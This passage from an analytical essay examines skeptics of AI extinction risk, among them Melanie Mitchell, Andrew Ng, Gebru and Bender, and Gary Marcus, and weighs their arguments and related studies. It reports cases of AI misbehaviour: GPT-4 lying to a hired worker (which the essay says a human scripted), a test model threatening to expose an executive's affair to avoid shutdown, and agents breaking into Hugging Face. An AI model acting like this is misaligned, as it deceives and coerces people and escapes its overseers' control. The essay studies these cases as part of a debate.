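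Mitchell therefore accepted that several near-term harms were real and that misuse was a danger, though a limited one. In each case, people do the harm or AI worsens an existing social problem. She did not accept that an AI system might pursue aims of its own.

### Why she called extinction speculative

Mitchell's main reason was that AI systems have no agency. She told The Hub that they "don't want anything" and are tools that people use. She also thought that language models lack much of what people know. Babies learn how the world works by acting on it, and people never write down much of that knowledge, so a system trained only on text cannot learn it.

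Both points described the chatbots of 2023 reasonably well. The point about agency has held up less well, because AI agents now carry out long tasks by themselves. Instrumental convergence does not depend on feelings, so Mitchell could still deny that these agents want anything in the way a person does without refuting it.

Mitchell's best evidence came from checking a news story herself. The *New York Times* had reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out programs) and lied about why it needed help. Mitchell found that the model could not reach the web or hire anyone. A person had suggested using a worker from the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit and had typed in everything. The same check is worth making whenever somebody describes an AI as acting by itself. It gives a different result for the Hugging Face intrusion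 of July 2026, because nobody had chosen that target for OpenAI's agents.

Mitchell offered two explanations for why intelligent people believe AI could cause human extinction. Researchers like to think that their work could change the fate of humanity, and can come to believe their own speculations too strongly. It is also "great marketing" for a company to say that its product could destroy the world. These explanations would matter if the argument for extinction risk rested on its advocates' authority, but they do not show that any step in the argument is false.

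On stage, Mitchell attacked the argument itself, saying, in von Wendt's summary, that a superintelligent machine would be smart enough to understand what people really want. According to Video Highlight, her example was a machine told to fix climate change, which would know that its makers did not want it to do so by wiping them out. This is a good answer to stories in which a machine takes an order too literally. It doesn't answer the standard argument's claim that training may lead a system to pursue unintended goals, because a system could understand what people want without pursuing it, as a con artist does with a victim. One of von Wendt's readers thought that Bengio and Tegmark missed their chance to make this reply.

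Her point about resilience was stronger. Mitchell studies complex systems and knows they can be fragile, but she stressed that overlapping institutions and technologies also absorb shocks. History supports her on sudden shocks such as wars and epidemics, but it is a weaker guide to an opponent that could study those defences and adapt to them. Mitchell did not think AI would become such an opponent.

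Mitchell held these views before ChatGPT. In February 2021 she debated Stuart Russell on the Munk Debates podcast about whether the quest for "true AI" is one of the great existential risks of our time, according to CHAI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021). In a later public conversation at Princeton, published by Narayanan and Mitchell as *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, she was still collecting examples of AI failing at simple things. She had asked ChatGPT to draw a room without an elephant in it. It drew one with an elephant and assured her that there was none. Narayanan explained that the chatbot could not see the picture, because a separate program had drawn it. The example shows how unreliable a fluent system can be, but the fault came from connecting two programs badly, so it is weak evidence of how capable later systems will become.

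A limited search found no statement by Mitchell about extinction dated 2025 or 2026. Her position is therefore best cited as of 2023, and she may have changed it since.

### Whether the two sides talked past each other

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who agreed with Bengio and Tegmark, argued a few days after the debate that the speakers often answered different questions, moving from the motion to how soon dangerous AI might arrive, which policies would be wise and which problems deserve attention first. He also thought that LeCun was including future safety work in his forecast, while the other side wanted people to admit the danger so that somebody would do that work.

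Byrnes noted that Mitchell never said how many years she meant by the foreseeable future, and that people routinely plan infrastructure and pensions 30 years ahead. The interviews in The Hub support Byrnes on timing. Mitchell said that she could not possibly predict what AI would be like in 500 years, and her evidence concerned AI "right now" and in the near future. Bengio said he would be worried even if superhuman AI were 20 years away, because societies respond slowly, as they have to climate change. These positions are compatible. Because the motion had no deadline, Mitchell needed to show either that the danger would never come or that it was too distant to prepare for.

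Listeners easily confused forecasts about AI capability with forecasts about catastrophe. Even von Wendt, who knew the subject well, made this mistake in his analysis. He first recorded Bengio as putting the probability of an existential catastrophe at 10 to 50 per cent. Bengio wrote in to say that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

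Byrnes was also largely right about priorities. Mitchell said that talk of extinction draws attention away from disinformation and bias. Byrnes answered that if AI has more than a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, the risk deserves attention however serious the other problems are, and if the chance is minute, it deserves none. The audience therefore had to estimate the probability first. Mitchell could fairly reply that she had already argued it was negligible and was now explaining what followed. But listeners who did not accept her estimate had no reason to accept her view of priorities.

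The two sides engaged with each other more directly on misuse, which is not on Byrnes's list. Tegmark told The Hub that AI could wipe people out by going rogue, being used maliciously, or outcompeting them. In malicious use, he said, the AI obeys its owner, and the human is unaligned. Asked for the one thing he wanted the audience to remember, Bengio described people who would give very powerful machines dangerous instructions out of malice or misunderstanding. Both men regarded misuse as a sufficient reason to vote for the motion, even if engineers solved misalignment completely.

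Mitchell agreed that malicious users were the most plausible danger but denied that they could do enough damage. That left the factual questions of how much destructive power AI adds and how well societies would withstand it. The speakers could have debated these without misunderstanding each other.

Some of the dispute over misuse was still about definitions. According to Video Highlight, Mitchell argued that people's harmful use of technology does not make AI research and development itself an existential threat. Griffiths's definition, though, depends on how large and permanent the damage is, so a catastrophe that people could not have caused without AI would seem to count.

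Another problem with the high bar was that it excluded disasters from which civilisation would probably recover, even an engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity. Someone who expected AI to help cause one could still have voted with Mitchell and LeCun, and the motion did not require any of the speakers to say how likely such a pandemic was.

### From lost jobs to lost control

Mitchell had accepted that AI might disrupt economies, and Tegmark's scenario about competition began with a similar harm. He told The Hub that companies that keep human workers would lose to those that replace them with AI. The same pressure would then apply to chief executives, generals and whole governments, until people were neither in control nor needed. In this argument, job loss leads to loss of control without any machine having to rebel or even disobey.

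Griffiths put a version of Tegmark's scenario to Mitchell. She replied that people are a big part of what AI is, and that she saw no evidence that it would become capable and autonomous enough to replace every aspect of their working lives. She accepted that jobs might be lost but rejected the claim about capability that the rest of the scenario depends on, so further agreement about unemployment would not have helped Tegmark's case.

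Mitchell, by contrast, used the harms she accepted as a reason to talk about something other than extinction. Her opponents did little to connect those harms, such as disinformation and bias, to misalignment. Byrnes didn't start from them either when he described how he would try to persuade her. He would have argued that nobody should be almost certain that human-level AI is more than 30 years away, that 30 years is still foreseeable, that a machine can understand morality without caring about it, and that a danger can be real before anyone has a tested mathematical model of it.

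He did mention one possible connection. Large trained models are very hard to inspect, which makes both a harmful recommendation system and an uncontrolled AI harder to correct. A hiring program that learns to prefer men could have served as an example, since it has learned something its makers did not intend and may not notice. Mitchell might well have answered that such a program has no goals, but the conversation would at least have been about misalignment.

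People who analysed the debate afterwards disagreed about why Bengio and Tegmark had not done better. Von Wendt, who admitted to being heavily biased in their favour, guessed that Mitchell's flat dismissal had made LeCun look like a moderate. He also thought her simple claims, such as that people have always feared new technology, were easier to follow than arguments about AI goals. On the podcast MLST, Tim Scarfe and David Foster instead thought the problem was that Tegmark had speculated about AI's destructive power without giving a credible mechanism for extinction. Ng made much the same complaint later that year.

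### Ng's letter of June 2023

Ng had been dismissive of AI risk for years. In 2015 he compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #5*. He was more open in early June 2023, a week after Bengio, Hinton and others signed the statement on extinction. In *Existential Risk?*, a letter in his weekly newsletter, The Batch, he admitted that he struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction".

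The same letter contains his fullest list of the dangers he accepts: bias, unfairness, inaccurate outputs, job displacement and concentration of power. In the next sentence he says that AI's overall effect is a massive contribution to society. He proposes no remedy of his own for any of the five dangers, and he leaves out misuse, which Mitchell found the most plausible of her opponents' arguments. He comes closest to expressing alarm when he says he worries more about job displacement than the investor Marc Andreessen does. In the terms used for the imaginary professor, Ng mostly makes the weakest kind of concession, that a harm exists.

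Ng then cites several other people's objections to talk of extinction, including an article in *The Atlantic* by Matteo Wong that called such talk a decoy. Ng adds that while regulators work on stopping AI from launching nuclear weapons by itself, they are not passing rules on data privacy, transparency or competition, which technology companies would like less. He is using these concerns, which many people who fear extinction share, as a reason to discuss something other than extinction.

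But Ng thought highly of some of the signatories, so he felt "an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind". He promised to talk to people who could explain the danger and to report what he learned, and he asked readers whom to approach.

### What Ng and Hinton agreed on

Ng spoke to Hinton, among others, that month. Analytics India Magazine's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution* reports that they agreed AI researchers should try to reach a consensus about risks, as climate scientists have about global warming, and should settle whether language models understand what they are saying.

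Hinton wanted consensus because politicians will ask researchers for technical advice, and while researchers disagree, anyone can pick the opinion that suits their agenda. He hoped researchers could at least agree on some of the main threats and how urgent they are. The comparison with climate science is limited because climate scientists reached agreement with the help of long records of a change already under way. There can be no such record of human extinction, so AI researchers would have to agree on smaller questions whose answers bear on it.

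Whether models understand is one of these smaller questions. Some researchers think of a language model as a set of statistics about which words occur together. Hinton said that to predict the next word well, a model has to build features of words and combine them in complex ways, and that this is a form of understanding. Mitchell had emphasised how much a system trained on text must be missing. If researchers came to share Hinton's view, the standard argument's claim about capability would look more plausible. They could still disagree about whether such systems would develop unintended goals or escape correction.

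Neither point of agreement started from bias, lost jobs or concentrated power. Ng and Hinton usefully agreed on how scientists should deal with their disagreement, but that agreement was not about a risk.

Ng may have had a similar conversation with Bengio, but a limited search turned up no account of one.

### Ng's verdict in October 2023

Ng reported back, as he had promised, in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, a Halloween 2023 letter in The Batch. He wrote that the people he had consulted worried mainly that someone might use AI to make a biological weapon, or that an AI might unintentionally drive people extinct, as people have done to other species. He found these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and thought they amounted to saying that it could happen. He said he could not prove that it wouldn't, any more than he could prove that radio signals from Earth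 would not attract hostile aliens.

Ng was right to ask for details and to say that a bare possibility is not a reason for policy. But judging how likely extinction is doesn't require proving it impossible, and his comparison with attracting aliens doesn't help with that judgment, because several companies are spending heavily to build machines that outperform people and none is trying to attract aliens. The analogy with other species depends on AI becoming far more powerful than people, and Ng could have disputed that. Instead he dismissed the arguments as a whole, so it is hard to tell which claim he rejects or what evidence would change his mind.

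In the June letter, Ng was mainly puzzled by talk of extinction, with some concern that it wasted regulators' time. By October he considered it harmful in itself. School students taking courses from Kira Learning, a company in which his investment fund has a stake, had said they were uneasy about AI because it might cause human extinction. Ng also feared that lobbyists would use the idea to win licensing rules that would hold back open-source developers. He believed that many of the people who worried were sincere, but he said that others gained attention, donations or campaign money from spreading fear.

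The conversations did not bring Ng closer to the views of the people he consulted, and he ended the year more hostile to their cause. This is only one case, and the people he spoke to may have explained themselves badly, but it counts against the idea that civil discussion between researchers who respect each other is enough to bring them closer together. Ng had known some of his opponents for a long time. He had taught machine learning to Sam Altman at Stanford, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023).

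### Ng's statements since 2023

In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in The Batch, Ng discussed the motives of people who argue for AI doom rather than their arguments. He wrote that companies training large models had pushed governments to burden their competitors, and that a few entrepreneurs had used the supposed dangers of their technology to interest investors. A blog reposted the letter in December 2025, but it appears to date from 2024, when Ng also opposed California's SB 1047, because it refers to the previous year's Halloween edition.

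Ng's latest statement on extinction came on 17 September 2026, nine days after Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. Ng called the warnings science fiction and a public-relations wave meant to shape regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). He had told a US Senate forum the same thing in 2023.

The blogger Scott Alexander answered accusations of this kind a month later in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He pointed out that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies to promote. This is a strong reply to the claim that the warnings began as a commercial tactic, but a weaker one to the charge that companies now exploit a fear they sincerely hold.

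Ng's views on two of the harms he listed in June 2023 have also developed. In 2026 he told readers there would be no AI "jobpocalypse". That doesn't rule out some job losses, but the emphasis is very different from 2023, when he singled out job displacement as a harm that worried him more than it worried Andreessen. His concern about concentrated power has become more specific. In another 2026 letter he wrote that the US government and Anthropic had both shown their power to control access to AI by restricting what others could do with the most advanced models. His remedy was open platforms, which, like LeCun's open models, would limit what companies and governments can do but would not make an AI system easier to control.

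## Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and the claim that extinction talk distracts

Gebru and Bender had worked for years on several of the dangers Ng listed in June 2023. They reject the risk of extinction more completely than Ng does, and they think talking about it makes present harms worse.

### The statement of March 2023

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit whose president is Max Tegmark, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Signatories included Elon Musk and Gary Marcus. Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* quotes the letter's warning about "digital minds" that not even their creators can "understand, predict, or reliably control".

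The letter's first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues criticised the trend towards ever larger language models. They thought these models wasted energy and absorbed prejudice from their training text. A "stochastic parrot" is a system that strings words together according to how they usually combine, without understanding what they mean. Google, where Gebru co-led the ethical AI team, fired her in 2020 for writing the paper, according to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026). She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

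On 31 March Gebru and Bender answered FLI, together with their co-authors Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (who had worked on AI ethics at Google, and is not the Melanie Mitchell of the Munk Debate). PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reproduces the dangers they wanted people to look at:

- Companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale, to make products that profit a handful of firms.
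- Synthetic media are multiplying, which reproduces systems of oppression and makes it harder to know what to believe.
- Power is gathering in a few hands, which deepens social inequality.

In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and their co-authors wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. They agreed with some of FLI's proposals, such as watermarks that help people tell real media from synthetic, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

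FLI replied that it recognised present harms, including discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and environmental damage. Tegmark said that citing people meant only that they endorsed the sentence in question. That defence doesn't work, because the sentence was about AI with "human-competitive intelligence", an idea the four authors objected to.

Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whom FLI had also cited, had a different complaint. She had argued that existing AI could already worsen existential dangers by influencing decisions about climate change and nuclear war. On her view, near-term harms can contribute to a global catastrophe even if AI never reaches human level. Neither FLI's letter nor the reply to it developed this connection.

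### Why "concession" is the wrong word

LeCun, Melanie Mitchell and Ng each accepted some risks while arguing against a larger one. Gebru and Bender were already working on exploited workers, biased models and corporate power before the pause letter, so they weren't conceding anything by raising those harms. DAIR studies, among other things, refugees who do poorly paid work for AI companies and are also among the people AI harms most. FLI came closer to making a concession in March 2023, when it affirmed a list of harms much like those Gebru and Bender had raised.

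Their position is much stronger than Ng's. They call these harms real, rank them above extinction and ask for rules that would cost companies money. But they do not accept that an AI system might do harm on its own. They write that the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems".

Some of Gebru and Bender's own findings come close to the standard argument's claim about unintended goals. A model that picks up racism from its training text will insult people even if its users are honest and its developers didn't want it to. Gebru and Bender would call this negligence by the developers. Someone worried about misalignment would agree and add that the training produced behaviour nobody chose.

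The difficulty is the next step, in which the system has a goal. The four authors hold that such language exaggerates what the software can do and deceives people into imagining a sentient being behind it, which they count as a harm. To discuss misalignment in its usual terms, they would have to use language they have spent years telling others to avoid. Russell stated the argument without those terms when he worked out the coffee robot's expected reward, but public warnings about AI seldom put it that way.

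### The distraction claim as an argument

Margaret Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, developed the point that August in Scientific American (*AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*). Their examples of harm were wrongful arrests, the spread of surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. They urged policymakers to rely on research into such harms, including damage to the welfare state and heavier policing of Black and Indigenous families.

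Their claim amounts to this:

1. The public, legislators and funders have limited attention to give to AI.
2. Stories about extinction take some of it away from harms that are happening now.
3. AI companies gain, because they face less scrutiny for those harms and because the stories make their products look powerful.

Many others have made similar arguments. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said the pause letter distracted from "the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". The editors of *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about a future doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how societies assess risk, criticises that editorial at length. Six days after Coxon's resignation, Lennard complained in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (14 September 2026) that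 framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

Social scientists can test whether extinction stories draw attention away from problems such as bias. Whether companies gain from those stories is a separate, political question about interests and lobbying. Companies might profit from sounding dangerous even if nobody forgot about bias, and attention might shift to extinction without any company benefiting.

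The claim also doesn't establish how likely extinction is. As at the Munk Debate, the word "distraction" applies only if the danger is negligible. Gebru and Bender think it is, because of their beliefs about the technology, so the distraction claim follows from their skepticism and can't be a reason for it.

### Testing whether attention moves

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction claim on 10,800 people. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They published their hypotheses in advance, and nobody took part twice.

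The researchers divided participants into four groups. One read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated, among other things, how capable AI was of causing a harm, how likely the harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

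The extinction headlines made people take extinction more seriously, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If attention were fixed, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table shows how the extinction headlines affected those ratings. The last column shows how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, corrected for the number of comparisons.

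| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
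| Size of impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Size of impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, though only the February one is clearly different from zero. The exception is May's fall of 0.42, which is what the distraction claim predicts but narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. The June experiment was larger and did not reproduce it. The June figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as big as May's. In June, participants in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

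Hoes and Gilardi's result is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It is less decisive about whether these concerns compete for limited attention, because a participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, while a senator planning one hearing has to choose. Their earlier experiments included a ranking task and a petition, but their published test of the distraction claim uses the ratings. They also measured the effect of five headlines, which may differ from the effect of months of coverage.

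Above all, the experiments tested the public, while Myers West had been talking about regulators. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating chatbots as if they were people, accepts the experiments as evidence against the claim that extinction talk distracts individuals. But it leaves open whether such talk diverts institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

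Extinction talk may not have drawn much public attention away from other harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that campaigns about existential risk had failed to mobilise people for long, and that concern rose more when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. Their finding may be out of date, because Coxon's resignation brought talk of extinction to a far larger audience the following September.

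### Legislators and money

Evidence about legislators is much thinner, and some of the best comes from the critics themselves. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, the 4 May 2026 episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2026) played clips from a panel on extinction that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted. Sanders complained that the Senate had never discussed the subject seriously. Bender pointed out that one of the nine AI forums Senator Chuck Schumer held was entirely about it. She considers the danger imaginary, so she objects to even one forum, but the other eight were on other subjects, so it is hard to argue that extinction took over the agenda.

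Hanna was frustrated that Sanders mentioned data centres and labour only in passing. But Hanna's guest Maréchal, a policy researcher at Northeastern University, had attended a press conference a few weeks earlier where Sanders and union leaders talked almost entirely about labour, and she praised it. Two events by one senator can't settle whether extinction talk distracts from other harms, but they suggest that Sanders added extinction to his worries about labour rather than replacing them.

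Sanders shares Gebru's and Bender's distrust of technology companies, but he came to believe that AI could escape human control. Maréchal had asked around Washington how this happened, but nobody knew. She suspected he had fallen for the fallacy that the enemy of my enemy is my friend, since people who fear extinction also quarrel with the industry. Bender thought he was drawn to the idea of being the hero who saves humanity. Neither explanation considers that the arguments may have persuaded him.

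Extinction talk is more likely to distract through funding than through headlines, because a foundation that pays for one kind of research has less left for another. Maréchal said that effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good and often rank AI among the greatest dangers, were funding think tanks, fellowships and congressional primaries, but she gave no figures. PC Gamer reported that the Musk Foundation was FLI's largest listed donor in 2021, at about 3.5 million euros, though Tegmark denied that Musk had any part in drafting the pause letter. People who fear extinction do have money to spend, but to show that it displaces other research, someone would have to find out whether the donors would otherwise have paid for work on bias or labour.

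### Whether the companies gain

Gebru gave her fullest recent account of the political premise in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (1 October 2026), after winning a Right Livelihood Award. She said that Musk, Altman and Amodei market their systems as "superintelligent" when they should be discussing how faulty and unreliable those systems are. She accused them of lobbying for self-regulation so that nobody could hold them liable under existing laws, and called the result "regulatory capture".

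LeCun used the same phrase in 2023 for nearly the opposite danger. He feared that executives would obtain strict rules, whereas Gebru fears that they will obtain hardly any. A company could pursue both aims at once by supporting licences for future models while resisting lawsuits over present ones. But a critic needs to say which is happening because the remedies conflict, and fewer restrictions would address LeCun's concern but not Gebru's.

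The events of September 2026 fit neither version very well. The warnings led Sanders to announce a bill that would pause AI development, which no company would choose to avoid oversight, though the bill may never pass. Gebru could also be right about the executives' motives but wrong about the danger. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, observe that the executives may be trying to fool everyone while AI also threatens to kill everyone.

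### The TESCREAL critique

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have also tried to explain where the preoccupation with extinction comes from. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, which DAIR's *TESCREAL* lists:

- transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human bodies and minds
- extropianism, an early and especially optimistic branch of it
- singularitarianism, which expects machine intelligence to accelerate beyond human understanding
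- cosmism, which looks forward to minds spreading through space
- rationalism, here meaning an internet community devoted to better reasoning
- effective altruism
- longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people who may live in the far future

DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* asks why so many companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do nearly any intellectual task. It traces the ideals behind much of this effort to the Anglo-American eugenics movement. It also groups hopes that AI will bring utopia with fears that it will bring apocalypse, because both assume an almost all-powerful machine. Gebru, Bender and their colleagues had already linked the Future of Life Institute to longtermism in their March 2023 statement, and objected to a philosophy that weighs trillions of hypothetical people against those alive today.

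In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions, with good reason, whether the label is informative. It covers both people racing to build AGI and people who want governments to ban it, so it doesn't indicate which policy someone supports. It also leaves out some people who fear extinction from AI. Hinton and Bengio spent decades developing neural networks before they began to warn about them, and Hanna herself describes the two men as scientists who went astray.

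A history of the movements also can't refute the standard argument, because none of that argument's six claims mentions utopia, eugenics or future generations. Gebru and Torres can answer that they set out to explain an industry's ambitions, not to refute that argument. Globaia, which has published a simplified guide to the paper, stresses that the paper's claim is about the ideologies driving the race to AGI, and that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to those ideologies. On that reading, the critique can help explain why certain ideas attracted money and talent early on. It also gives Gebru a reason to distrust the people who warn of extinction, which makes her less likely to examine the standard argument in its strongest form.

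### "The AI Con" and the agents of 2026

Bender and Hanna extended the distraction claim to a whole industry in their 2025 book, *The AI Con*. The publisher's description presents fears that AI will take over the world, or replace doctors and teachers, as symptoms of corporate hype. A KQED interview sums up their view of AI's boosters and doomers as two sides of the same coin. They think both groups tell people that immensely powerful AI is inevitable.

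According to a passage that Religion News Service quotes, nearly all doomers consider AI development "a net good", and many have built careers on it. Bender and Hanna allow that some who sign public warnings are sincere. Their description of doomers fits Hubinger, who backed Coxon's warning and still works at Anthropic, but not Coxon, who resigned, or the supporters of a ban on superintelligence.

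The book's weakest part is its account of what AI can do. A hostile review, *"The AI Con" Con*, says that the book's description would have suited the systems of 2020, and AI has since moved further from it. In the May 2026 podcast, Bender said she thought superintelligence was "never gonna happen", and described agents as text generators connected to other software so that they take "random actions" in the world. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face two months later were not acting at random. In the same podcast, Hanna dismissed the statement that leading companies use AI to write almost all their code, though AI does now write most of it.

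Bender and Hanna had a stronger case about evidence. Tegmark had told Sanders's audience that an AI, after learning that an executive planned to shut it down, threatened to reveal his affair. Bender and Hanna objected that this came from an artificial test by Anthropic, which Bender likened to interactive fiction. Tegmark's version made it easy to imagine a real company and a real affair. But calling the episode fiction settles less than Bender supposed, because if a model is connected to a working email account, the text it produces gets sent, and the recipient can't tell whether it was written as fiction.

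A limited search found no comment by Gebru or Bender on the July intrusion. Gebru's latest interview, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), published on 5 November, covers the conduct of technology executives, how language models work and the environmental cost of data centres. Her principle that responsibility lies with the builders still applies to the intrusion, since OpenAI had failed to contain its agents. People who fear loss of control would agree, but they would also ask why the agents chose that target. It is unclear how that question fits into a theory in which only people and corporations act.

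## Gary Marcus on catastrophe short of extinction

Gary Marcus shared many of Gebru's and Bender's worries about existing AI, but he signed the pause letter they condemned. He studied child psychology before founding Geometric Intelligence, a machine learning company that Uber later bought. He accepts more of the case for loss of control than LeCun, Melanie Mitchell or Ng, and in 2025 he raised his estimate of the chance of extinction.

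### Mediocre AI with wide access

Just before the letter was published in March 2023, Marcus wrote in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*: "Is AI going to kill us all? I don't know, and you don't either." He agreed with LeCun that language models were an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI, and he did not expect machines to begin rapidly improving themselves soon. His immediate worry was "mediocre AI", unreliable software that huge numbers of people use and that companies were connecting to the outside world. Adept.AI, for example, had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any program.

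Marcus thought the damage someone can do depends less on intelligence than on power, which is often a matter of access. A fool with the nuclear codes could destroy the world, and an unreliable model with access to important systems could do grave harm without being able to outwit anyone. Criminals could also use such a model. He cited Europol's warnings about phishing, impersonation and terrorist propaganda, and suggested that terrorists using AI might set off a nuclear war or spread a pathogen worse than Covid-19. He also used the story of GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA to ask what such a model could do "in the hands of a bad actor", so Melanie Mitchell's correction of that story hardly affects his point.

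These dangers are misuse and accident, but Marcus added that "the real issue is control". He wrote that developers had little control over their existing models, and that people should treat these as a dress rehearsal for later models that might be harder to control. Hardly anyone at the Munk Debate connected present faults to future loss of control.

Marcus supported a pause in AI development partly because he thought control over the systems was weak. According to the Taipei Times (2023), he was alarmed that OpenAI was releasing its latest model with Microsoft, and he told the interviewer that people were building systems they could not control very well. He was not very concerned about extinction for the time being, because "the scenarios are not that concrete". When Altman, Hinton and others signed the statement on extinction in May 2023, Marcus did not join them, as CGTN's *ChatGPT's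 human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) noted.

Marcus's list of present harms has since grown. In *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, Moriarty (2026) reported on 5 October that Marcus expected AI to cause deaths and thought that neither self-regulation nor the White House's safety frameworks would prevent them. Later that month, in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, Marcus (2026) listed deepfake pornography, phishing, disinformation, surveillance and a wave of hacks that some were calling "Black October". He thought the effects on employment had been milder than some people expected, but wrote that it was not hard to argue that generative AI had been "a net detriment to society".

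### Two probabilities

Later in 2023, in *p(doom)*, Marcus distinguished two probabilities that people often conflate. The first, p(doom), is Silicon Valley's half-joking name for the chance that humans go extinct soon, say within a hundred years. The second, which he called p(catastrophe), is the chance of an incident that kills at least 1 per cent of the population, or about 80 million people today. He thought Covid had killed a tenth of that share.

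Extinction would require killing everyone everywhere on earth, and Marcus doubted that even a nuclear war would do that. He found catastrophe much easier to imagine. For instance, criminals who had bet on falling share prices might use AI to shut down the American power grid and internet. The United States might then wrongly blame Russia, and the conflict could escalate into war.

The two probabilities also depend on different conditions. People usually argue about the chance of doom if superintelligence exists. Marcus wanted them to consider the chance of catastrophe if AI is widely used, which it already is, so even someone who regards superintelligence as science fiction can't dismiss his question on that ground.

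Marcus's definition of catastrophe includes extinction, so extinction cannot be more likely than catastrophe over the same period. That doesn't settle which deserves more attention, because extinction would kill a hundred times as many people as the smallest catastrophe he counts. A 1 per cent chance of extinction therefore means as many expected deaths as a certain catastrophe of that minimum size. If expected deaths are the measure, Marcus can put catastrophe first only if extinction is very unlikely or the probable catastrophes are far larger than his minimum.

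Marcus has rarely given figures. In March 2023 he mentioned 1 per cent, but only as a thought experiment. In May 2025 he debated Liron Shapira, who thinks doom likely. Doom Debates' *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira* (2025) advertised the episode as a dispute between Shapira's estimate of about 50 per cent and Marcus's of less than 1. Marcus recalls that catastrophe then seemed likely to him and extinction "vanishingly unlikely". By July his estimate had risen to "maybe 3%", as he explained in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*.

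The reason was Elon Musk, whose company xAI had released a chatbot, Grok 4, and for days could not stop it producing antisemitic and sexually violent text. Musk said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he would like to be alive to see it even if it wasn't. He also hoped to build billions of robots, and the US Defense Department had begun using Grok. Marcus feared that someone so powerful and reckless might spread a badly controlled AI across the world, and he stressed that the AI would not have to be very intelligent.

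Two concerns that many skeptics share, about concentrated power and unreliable software, led Marcus to raise his estimate of the risk of extinction. He did so without relying on the standard argument's claim about instrumental convergence. In the scenario that frightened him, the system doesn't need to seek power because its owner gives it power.

A limited search found no figure from him after July 2025. Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, complained that people put probabilities on extinction with no framework for assigning them. Marcus had answered a similar complaint in 2023 by saying that being unable to estimate a danger doesn't protect anyone from it. He was right, but that inability also makes his move from under 1 per cent to 3 per cent better evidence of growing alarm than of the size of the risk.

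### The review of 2025 and the post of September 2026

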